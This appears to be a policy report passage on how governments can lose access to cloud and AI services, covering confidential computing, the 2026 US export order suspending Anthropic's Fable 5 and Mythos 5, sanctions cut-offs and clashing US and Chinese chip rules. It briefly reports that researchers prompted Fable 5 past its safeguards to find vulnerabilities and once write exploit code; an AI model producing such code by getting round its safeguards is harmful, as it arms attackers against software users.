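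The cloud company's administrators can then see that a job is running, how long it takes and how much data it moves, but not its content. Confidential computing appears to slow processing only slightly. In 2024, engineers at Phala Network, which sells the technology, measured a slowdown of less than 7 per cent for typical language model queries on Nvidia's H100. Phala has an interest in reporting a low figure, but a ministry can repeat the measurement on its own workload in an afternoon.

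The technology is weakest against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025 American university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors and used them to forge attestation reports, including reports that would make a fake setup look like a protected Nvidia one. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against someone who can open the machine. The ministry most wants to exclude the cloud company, but that company owns the building and employs the people who can open the machines.

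The ministry must also trust the chip designers, who write the firmware and hold the master keys behind the signed reports. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so confidential computing moves some of the ministry's trust from one US company to another, and a backdoor in the chip would defeat it. The ministry must still trust the contractor, because a faulty application inside the sealed area can write the whole prompt to an ordinary log.

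This protection still means that a cloud company could not answer a US warrant just by copying files. It would have to tamper with its own servers, or a chip designer would have to sign a false report. US courts have not settled how far the government can force a company to defeat its own security. The best-known attempt, the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple write software to unlock an iPhone, ended without a ruling after the FBI got into the phone another way.

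For the benefits ministry, external keys and confidential computing together would block most routine access by the cloud company. They would also hide the claims from anyone who had broken into the Huawei network, if the encryption began at the caseworker's computer. But losing the keys would lock the ministry out of its own records, so it would need a second key device in another building and staff who had practised using it.

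## How a government can be cut off

Encryption can stop a cloud company from reading a claimant's file, but the company can still shut off the service. A ministry can lose access to hosted models, accounts, updates or spare parts if the supplier's government orders it, the supplier decides to stop, or someone sends a remote command to equipment already installed. The best-documented case in AI began on a Friday afternoon in June 2026 and lasted eighteen days.

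### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners who used it to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report.

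Accounts of that Friday differ. One source said officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Washington time, cited a national security threat without explaining it and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw the models. Axios reported this account, and Daily Sabah repeated it in *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that nobody in government had raised such a threat before. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the administration had asked the company to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that the company refused. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both versions in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, a commentary in the legal publication Lawfare.

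The formal letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The company had received the first call a little over four hours before the order, but its customers had no notice.

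Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best model apart from the two it had disabled. A ministry that relied on Fable 5 could have moved to a weaker Anthropic model that evening if its contractor had built the application to allow it. Many customers had not prepared. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses stopped mid-task and usually had no remedy under their contracts. Continuity plans normally assume that a supplier will fix its own failure, but Anthropic could not lift a legal prohibition.

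On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, and every partner was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5, the model ordinary customers had used, still required a licence until Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 on its own platforms on 1 July and promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. A government that bought the model through one of those clouds could therefore have waited longer than one that bought it directly.

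When customers regained access, Anthropic had added a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. In negotiations that did not include foreign customers, Anthropic promised US officials expanded early access to its future models and their safeguards.

It is disputed whether the order protected anyone. Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities when it tested them on the same tasks. If that is right, the order kept allies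 from using Fable 5 without denying China the capability described in the report. Anthropic is an interested party, but its claim is specific enough for others to test.

### The legal basis and the lawsuit

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a particular activity. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

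The letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

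Both are awkward legal bases for what the letter did. A customer of a hosted model receives answers, while the model stays on the company's servers. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the power already existed. The military intelligence provision also concerns particular countries, whereas the letter applied equally to civilians in Britain and officers in Russia.

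Rozenshtein nevertheless finds the legal basis plausible on its face. A control on the model's weights would fit the statute best, but would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. A control on dangerous outputs, such as attack code, could be defended because the regulations cover information needed to use controlled items. A ban on all foreign use also depends on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block those outputs, which the two sides disputed.

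Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable 5 and employed developers in Canada. Legion argued that no existing export category covers access to a model in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and asked the judge to cancel the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which restored Legion's access but left open whether the department had the power to cut it off. Filing the suit alone took Legion eleven days, so litigation is a poor remedy for an office that has to pay benefits every month.

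Governments can also deny access by restricting the release of new models. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. Ministries abroad could not buy the new models, but the decision drew much less attention because nobody lost a service they were already using.

### How allied governments reacted

The order came three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met at Evian, France. DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) reports that Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused. President Emmanuel Macron said France would not buy such models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, who attended as a guest, called for broad access to American models.

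The European Union had a particular grievance because Anthropic had offered it access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the order took that access away days later. "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe," the European Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI takes centre stage at G7*. The Commission accepted that powerful models might need controls but objected to being treated like everyone else. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises France's government on digital policy, wrote in *Dependence Day?* (2026) that the kill switch was no longer hypothetical.

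The summit produced no exemption, but leaders discussed a plan to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models for cyber defence, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. Ministers were to finish the details in September. Nine days after the summit, Washington exempted only American companies and agencies. Fable 5 became available again after Anthropic satisfied the Commerce Department about its safeguards, and the published terms include nothing the allies asked for. This is discouraging for a third country without Britain's or France's standing in Washington.

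### Earlier cut-offs by American suppliers

In February 2025 President Trump authorised sanctions over the International Criminal Court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, and Washington put the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, on the sanctions list. American companies may not provide services to a listed person without permission, so the government did not need to give Microsoft a separate order. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

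Microsoft said it was in contact with the court throughout the process that ended in the disconnection of the court's sanctioned official. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. Both statements can be true, and they leave open whether Microsoft or the court's own staff closed the account. The court's other staff stayed online, so the harm depended on whom Washington had sanctioned. In the running example, sanctions on the minister of social affairs would cut off her email, while sanctions on the ministry could cut off cloud services for the whole benefits system.

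Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, lost Microsoft services in July 2025 after the European Union sanctioned it. Nayara said Microsoft had abruptly cut it off from its own data and from software it had paid for. It argued that neither American nor Indian law required this, and sued in the Delhi High Court. Microsoft restored the services after about eight days and said it was discussing continuity of service with the EU. Nayara is a private company, but governments could face the same risk, because a supplier that operates worldwide may apply the law of any large market to customers elsewhere. A ministry that uses an American cloud can therefore be exposed to decisions by the EU as well as the United States.

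The pause in American help to Ukraine in March 2025 is the clearest example of a cut-off used as pressure on a government. After President Trump and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy quarrelled in public on 28 February, the United States stopped military aid and then intelligence sharing. It also suspended Ukraine's accounts in a US government system that distributes commercial satellite images. Maxar, an American company that supplies many of those images, confirmed that the government had made this decision and said each customer decides how to share the images it buys. Trump's envoy Keith Kellogg compared the pause to hitting a mule across the nose to get its attention. The United States resumed its help on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal.

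Ukraine was receiving aid and had no contract to enforce, so it was in a weaker position than a ministry that pays for a cloud region. But a ministry could be cut off the same way Ukraine was, by an administrator suspending its accounts. Companies also withdraw services under their own policies. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024, and in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies under Chinese ownership wherever they were based.

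### The Chinese record

In May 2025 Reuters reported that American specialists who take apart energy equipment had found undocumented cellular radios in some Chinese solar inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the power grid. The radios could have let someone bypass the owner's firewall. Reuters' two unnamed sources did not identify the manufacturers or say how many devices had the radios. Nobody has publicly shown one, and the Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the claim as a smear. The report alleges only that the radios could be used this way, and an undocumented radio could also be left over from a design that a factory reused for several products.

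Another inverter case is stronger evidence because the equipment was actually shut off. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and some other countries during a commercial dispute between Deye and its American partner, Sol-Ark. Reuters reported that someone had disabled them from China. There is no sign that the Chinese government was involved. The episode shows that a Chinese manufacturer could disable its equipment remotely and that a dispute over sales territories was enough to trigger a shutdown.

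In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in Norway's Oslo region, tested a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL inside a mountain, where outside signals could not interfere. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and run diagnostics, and had access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable, but could not drive it remotely. The Dutch bus had no remote updates. Yutong said that it follows local law and uses data from its buses for maintenance and improvement.

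Ruter found this ability but did not report that anyone had used it. Ruter could also cut the connection by removing the bus's SIM card, though the bus would then lose remote updates. The Danish operator Movia, which also has Yutong buses, pointed out that the problem applies to any vehicle with this kind of electronics, wherever it was made.

China's use of export controls on physical goods is as well documented as US use of them. In April 2025, in response to US tariffs, Beijing began requiring licences to export seven rare earth elements and the magnets that contain them. The magnets are used in cars, wind turbines and computers. The rule applied to every destination, so countries with no part in the tariff dispute also had to wait for licences. In May, China's exports of rare earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week.

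In October 2025 Beijing announced wider rules that covered foreign-made goods with small amounts of Chinese rare earths and singled out uses in advanced chips. The next month it suspended them for a year as part of a truce with Washington. Also in October, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a chipmaker with a Chinese owner, Beijing stopped the company's Chinese factory from exporting. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, but the ban forced Honda to cut production in North America.

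No comparable Chinese cut-off of an AI model is publicly known, but Beijing has some of the legal tools to impose one. In 2020 it added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted technology exports, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. In January 2026 it began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company with Chinese founders, complied with its export rules. Companies must also pass a security assessment before they offer a model to the Chinese public. Woodward and Rogoyski expect that China could restrict future generations of its companies' models. They cite *Fable of the Mythos Saga*, a July 2026 analysis from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, which argues that countries treating Chinese open-weight models as insurance against a US cut-off are exposed if Beijing changes its policy. Misuse of those models against Chinese interests might be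 enough to prompt that change.

Ordinary commercial reasons can also lead a Chinese developer to stop publishing weights. Alibaba released many of its Qwen models openly but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, for its own paid service.

| Case | What it shows | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Documented use | US government |
| Criminal Court prosecutor's email, 2025 | Documented use, unclear who closed the account | US sanctions, applied by Microsoft or the court |
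| Nayara Energy, 2025 | Documented use | Microsoft, after EU sanctions |
| Satellite images for Ukraine, 2025 | Documented use, as pressure | US government |
| Radios in solar inverters, 2025 | Alleged ability | Unknown |
| Deye inverters, 2024 | Reported use | Apparently the manufacturer |
| Yutong buses, 2025 | Demonstrated ability | No known use |
| Rare earths and Nexperia chips, 2025 | Documented use | Chinese government |
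| Chinese open-weight models | Some legal ability | No known use |

The American entries mostly concern digital services and the Chinese ones mostly concern goods, which reflects what each country sells. Very few governments outside China depend on a Chinese cloud for daily work, so Beijing has had little opportunity to switch one off. The lack of such a case is therefore weak evidence that it would hold back.

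### How quickly each layer fails

| Layer | When the service stops | What the record shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Within hours | Anthropic disabled Fable 5 the same evening |
| Cloud account | As soon as the company disables it | Nayara lost its data along with its software |
| Security updates | Not at first; risk grows with each newly published flaw | Salt Typhoon entered telecom networks through known flaws |
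| Spare parts | Months to years | Russian airlines still fly Western aircraft |
| New chips | When the ministry needs to expand or replace machines | US licence rule for five countries, November 2026 |
| Downloaded weights | Never, while there are machines to run them | Neither power has recalled a downloaded copy |

A supplier can cut off a hosted model fastest because it runs the model and needs to change only its own settings. A cloud provider can cut off an account just as quickly, and the damage is usually greater because the ministry can lose its application, case files, logs and backups together, not just one tool. The ministry's external encryption keys would not help, because the files they open would still be on the American company's disks. The ministry would need a recent copy of the data elsewhere.

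If security updates stop, systems keep working at first. The danger starts when someone publishes the next serious flaw, because attackers read the same announcements as the people who maintain the systems. A router or server that was fully updated in January may be easy to break into by spring. Washington or Beijing could cause this harm without visibly shutting anything down, and an affected ministry might blame the resulting break-in on ordinary criminals.

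Cutting off spare parts takes longer to have an effect, and owners can delay it further. Western companies stopped supplying parts for Russia's Boeing and Airbus aircraft in early 2022, but Russian airlines kept most of the aircraft flying for years by taking parts from grounded planes and buying others through third countries. Data-centre operators can do the same with servers if they have spares. A small ministry with eight AI servers and no spares could be in trouble after two or three faults.

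A ban on new chips takes longest to disrupt an existing service. The largest cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, which roughly indicates how long the machines remain worth running. The American rule of 19 November 2026 extends such a limit to third countries by requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The rule exempts companies with American headquarters or an American parent if the exporter reports the sales, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

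That exclusion changes the trade-off for the benefits ministry if it is in, say, Brazil. Its current US-owned cloud region could keep receiving new chips, while a domestic operator would have to apply for a licence. If the ministry moved to the domestic operator, fewer people could close its account, but the machines would be harder to replace. Installed chips would keep running in both cases, and the location checks Nvidia is introducing do not switch them off.

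The weights of a downloaded model do not expire, and changes in benefit rules are a smaller problem than they seem, because the assistant can look up the current rules. Keeping it resistant to new attacks is harder. A ministry that could get no new models after 2025 would be left with DeepSeek's weakness to hidden instructions, which GLM-5.2 resisted much better a year later. A licence can also restrict how a model may lawfully be used, even if the file still works. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, for instance, did not grant people and companies in the EU the right to use its image-reading models.

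In the benefits system, the longest-lasting layer runs on a cloud service that can fail within hours, so closing the cloud account would stop the assistant the same day. Recovery time would depend on whether the ministry had a second copy of the weights and files, somewhere to run them, and staff who had practised the switch.

### Whether losing customers holds suppliers back

Many people doubt that cut-offs will be common, because they are bad for business. Macron made this argument at Evian, saying that nobody will buy American AI if they fear it could be cut off at any moment. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the damage began immediately. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and advertised its borderless access. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on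 Alibaba's Qwen.

Models take time to build, so Z.ai and Rio must have started work well before 12 June, and the order influenced at most when and how they announced their models. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that rise predates the order, and price explains it at least as well as fear of being cut off. OpenRouter's customers are mainly software developers, who can change models far more easily than a ministry can.

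European governments were angry, but the EU depends on foreign suppliers for 70 per cent of its cloud computing. Nine days before the order, the Commission had published a plan for €422 billion of investment in chips, cloud and AI over a decade, but had not settled who would pay. Its draft rules would place a strong sovereignty requirement on only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, reports that the competition economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European suppliers, called the package "very feeble".

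In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because each new member gains most by joining where the others already are. This explains why states are often slow to leave networks they resent. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal authority over it and domestic institutions able to give the orders. It can then watch what passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

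Their leading example was SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. Under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012. Other states disliked this power but found it very hard to escape. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, Britain, France and Germany set up a separate payment channel called INSTEX. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023.

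Woodward and Rogoyski apply this account to the June order, which they describe as the closing of a chokepoint. They add that coercion encourages customers to leave and that repeated coercion makes them leave faster. They also note that the hub in AI, unlike SWIFT, is a handful of products and the clouds that serve them, not a network in the strict sense. This difference matters more than they allow. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a benefits ministry gains almost nothing from other ministries using the same model. If another model does the job adequately, the ministry can switch without waiting for the others.

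The fear of losing customers should restrain suppliers most at the model layer and least where substitutes are scarce. Events since 2022 mostly fit that pattern. Washington withdrew its order on Fable 5 after eighteen days. Rozenshtein had predicted that it would want a quick end because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. Washington has kept and tightened its chip controls on China since October 2022, and Huawei's output is still far too small to replace Nvidia's. China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and it kept the April 2025 licence requirements when it suspended the wider October rules. At Evian, Macron announced 195 projects worth €64 billion to reduce dependence on Chinese supply, but new mines and refineries usually take years to build (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026).

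China is a special case, because the US government accepts losing Chinese customers to slow a rival. It has treated other countries less consistently. In May 2025, after complaints from allies, it cancelled a worldwide system of chip limits before the main obligations took effect, then in November 2026 it imposed licence requirements on five countries. Commercial interest evidently influences these decisions, but officials' fear that chips will reach China can outweigh it.

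The people who decide on a cut-off also do not bear most of its commercial cost. Commerce made the decision in June, and Anthropic lost the revenue. In a crisis, a government may accept a company's lost sales. Ukraine was receiving aid, so it had no purchases to withdraw. A small country's threat to leave also carries less weight than the EU's, and even Britain could not get an exemption.

Companies have a stronger reason to resist. Microsoft restored Nayara's services within days of the lawsuit. Its promise to fight suspension orders in Europe helps when an order is legally doubtful or a legal department is over-cautious. The promise would do little against an order that takes effect immediately, because Microsoft would have to comply while it challenged the order.

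Commercial pressure makes a long cut-off of a hosted model less likely, but it does little to protect the benefits ministry from a short one. An eighteen-day outage would last more than half of a monthly payment cycle. If officials could no longer process claims without the assistant, some claimants would miss a payment before the supplier's government had time to reconsider.

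## When one supplier power penalises use of the other's technology

A ministry that buys technology from two rival states can also lose access to one supplier because of what it bought from the other. A country with a single foreign supplier does not face this risk. Each state can attach conditions to its own technology, and obeying one state can mean breaking the other's law. This can happen even when neither state has a dispute with the ministry.

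### The US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a press release that using certain Huawei Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate US export controls. BIS removed that phrase within days, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025). The underlying legal document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), does not contain the phrase and warns only that using the chips "risks violating" the controls.

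General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service an item covered by US export rules if they know that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. BIS applies it to Ascend chips in three steps:

1. Chinese designers probably used American design software, or their factories used machines based on American technology. US export rules therefore cover the chips even if no American company made them.
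2. Someone therefore needed a US licence to send the design files to the factory, and again to send the finished chips back to the designer.
3. Nobody is likely to have obtained those licences, so BIS presumes that the prohibition applies to anyone who handles the chips.

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D only as examples. In *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets the guidance as covering people and companies outside the United States as well as Americans. Penalties include fines, imprisonment and loss of export privileges. Losing export privileges would hurt a data-centre operator most, because it could no longer buy Nvidia chips.

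A buyer can protect itself by confirming with the supplier that both licences exist, but Huawei is unlikely to have them. BIS promises not to pursue anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse it.

The presumption has some factual support. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a processor made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US rules. China's Commerce Ministry complained that the softer wording left the substance of the restrictions unchanged, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025). The ministry was right, because the presumption and the penalties remain.

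### Conditions in the American AI Exports Program

The Ascend guidance threatens users of Chinese chips, while the American AI Exports Program rewards companies that sell complete American systems. On 1 April 2026 the Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose packages for foreign buyers, with a deadline of 30 June. Each package must cover five layers, which differ from those of the benefits system. CDO Magazine (2026) lists them as hardware, data pipelines and labelling, models, security, and applications. According to a commentary from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cloud and network equipment count as hardware.

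The main conditions concern content and ownership:

- *Hardware.* Commerce presumes that a package meets its US content requirement if at least 51 per cent of the value of the hardware layer is American, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*.
- *Models.* Americans must own most of a model's intellectual property, and nobody from a "country of concern", a category that includes China, may control it.
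- *Open-weight models.* An American firm must provide the integration, fine-tuning, security and support.
- *Participants.* No firm from a country of concern may supply any layer. Other foreign firms may join a group.

The US government can promote a designated package abroad, speed up its export licensing and refer buyers to sources of finance. The International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme, does not guarantee any of this support or that licences will be approved.

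These conditions apply to the sellers and the package they offer. The benefits ministry could buy such a package and keep its Huawei network, but the sellers could not include the ministry's Chinese model. The ministry would have to install and support that model separately.

Commerce also considers a proposal stronger if US backing could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. A government seriously considering Huawei may therefore get more attention from Washington than one that has already bought American technology.

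### The remote access rule

Since November 2023 the United States has required a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is in another country, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 31 May (2026). Such a company could still rent the same chips from a foreign data centre, because BIS had long treated cloud services as outside its rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

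The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed much of this gap on 19 November. The rule controls the movement of the chips and does not classify renting them as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

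The same rule separately requires a licence for chips going to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries, regardless of who uses the data centre.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. A ministry with eight AI servers, each holding eight H100s, would have about one-twelfth of the threshold amount.

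A foreign data centre with enough chips to cross the threshold now has to check several things about its users:

- *Ownership.* It must find out where each customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls the customer directly or indirectly. BIS had already told chip sellers in May 2025 to treat a customer whose parent they could not trace as a warning sign.
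- *Resale.* The rule covers indirect access, so the operator needs to know whether a customer is renting the capacity on to someone else.
- *Linked sites.* Data centres that share work over a network can count as one, even if each is below the threshold.
- *Later changes.* If the data centre starts providing significant computing power to a Chinese-owned company after the chips arrive, the operator must get a licence.
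- *Existing customers.* An operator that already served such companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk restrictions on future chips.

Operators do not need a licence under this part of the rule for commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users.

The case that prompted the rule shows that checking the name on a contract is not enough. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) repeats a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company owned by the Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor. The building's owner could have seen only a Malaysian tenant. On 23 November BIS added Speedmatrix and six other firms in South-East Asia to its Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American technology.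 *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026) reports that BIS cited the risk that the firms would divert advanced chips.

The rule also puts countries at risk of penalties. BIS says it will look for governments that tolerate evasion and consider restricting their exports to the United States, adding chip licence requirements or downgrading their status under US export rules. A ministry could therefore lose access to new chips because of what a private data centre elsewhere in the country did.

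### Beijing's legal warning

China responded to the Ascend guidance on 21 May 2025. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson warned that anyone, Chinese or foreign, who implements or helps implement the US measures might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, according to *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* in the newsletter Geopolitechs.

Article 12 of that 2021 law forbids organisations and individuals to carry out, or help carry out, foreign countries' "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens and companies. Chinese citizens and companies harmed by a violation can sue in a Chinese court for damages and an order to stop. Regulations issued in March 2025 also let officials summon offenders and order them to change their conduct. The law sets no performance threshold and names no particular chips, so it is much vaguer than the US rules. Companies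 with staff, property or customers in China face the most risk from it.

There is no publicly known case of Beijing or a Chinese court using the law to punish a company for refusing Ascend chips. Chinese courts have applied Article 12 in other fields. In 2024 a maritime court in Nanjing handled a claim against a European company that had withheld payment from a Chinese engineering firm because the firm was under US sanctions. The European company paid after mediation. Beijing has also repeatedly used other parts of the law to freeze the assets of American arms makers that sell to Taiwan.

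The closest case concerning Ascend chips involves TechInsights. In October 2025 China put the firm on its unreliable entity list, a separate blacklist that rests partly on the same law, and barred Chinese organisations from working with it. China accused the firm of helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies, among other things. The announcement did not mention TechInsights' analysis of Ascend chips, so a link is plausible but unproven. If the two are linked, Beijing punished the kind of technical analysis that the US guidance expressly permits.

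### A state data centre with both kinds of chip

Suppose the benefits ministry leaves its US-owned cloud for a data centre run by a state company. The company has 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips in one hall and several hundred Ascend 910C chips in another. It uses both types of chip to serve Alibaba's Qwen model to ministries, and it rents spare Nvidia capacity to private customers.

| Obligation | Who imposes it | How it can collide | Enforcement so far |
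|---|---|---|---|
| Do not use Ascend chips made without US licences | United States | Shutting the hall to obey may break Chinese law | No publicly known penalty for using the chips |
| Do not rent large amounts of Nvidia capacity to Chinese-owned firms without a licence | United States | A Chinese customer turned away could sue in China | In force since 19 November 2026; no publicly known penalty |
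| Do not buy Nvidia chips that someone exported illegally | United States | No direct collision | Seven firms blacklisted in the Megaspeed case |
| Do not help to enforce US measures against Chinese firms | China | Keeping the Ascend chips in use risks US penalties | No publicly known penalty over Ascend chips |
| Keep Chinese firms out of an AI Exports package | United States, on the sellers | A Chinese supplier could object to its exclusion | Sellers lose the programme's benefits |

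US and Chinese rules conflict most over the hall of Huawei Ascend chips. While the operator runs those chips, it is using items that BIS presumes were made in violation of US law. If it switches them off and records the US guidance as the reason, it creates evidence that it carried out an American measure. US regulators expect companies to document their checks, but Huawei could use these documents in a Chinese court. The safer course is to retire the hall for an ordinary reason, such as its electricity bill, and many operators would have a genuine one.

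Serving Qwen from the Nvidia hall is a smaller problem. The remote access rule concerns computing power supplied "to or for" a company from a listed country, but the ministries use this service, and Alibaba receives nothing when somebody downloads its weights. It is less clear whether the rule applies if the operator pays Alibaba a share of its revenue or lets Alibaba run the service, because the computing power might then be supplied "for" Alibaba.

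Rented capacity is easier to calculate. If Alibaba took 500 of the 1,000 chips, the total would be about 7.9 million units, below the threshold. Two Chinese-owned customers with 400 chips each would presumably exceed it together, since the threshold is an aggregate. The operator would then have to apply for a licence, limit how much they rent or turn one away. A refused customer could measure its loss and would know who caused it, so it would have a stronger claim under Article 12 than Huawei would over an empty hall.

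American rules are much more likely to lead to a penalty. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping about $72 million of foreign-made sensors and software to Huawei without licences, according to *News and Updates* from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Bosch had reported itself. The case involved selling to Huawei rather than using its products, but it shows that BIS can penalise companies outside the United States.

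BIS also uses General Prohibition 10 against equipment already in service. It keeps a public list of aircraft that nobody may maintain without permission, and removed eight belonging to the Belarusian airline Belavia in September 2025. It could publish a similar list of data centres. Suppliers would then stop servicing the listed centres, including their Nvidia halls as well as their Ascend ones.

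The Chinese threat is weaker in law but may be stronger outside the courts. A Chinese judgment would have little effect on a state company with no assets in China. But the company may depend on Huawei's engineers for the Ascend hall and the telecom network, or its government may owe money to Chinese banks. Beijing could use either to apply pressure without bringing a case.

### Chinese models on American clouds

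On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). *Distillation* means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

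An advisory only warns and does not prohibit use. More than ten weeks later, Amazon and other non-Chinese providers were still offering DeepSeek's latest model, as Bresnick and colleagues noted. If Washington went further, the effect on existing copies would depend on the legal instrument it chose.

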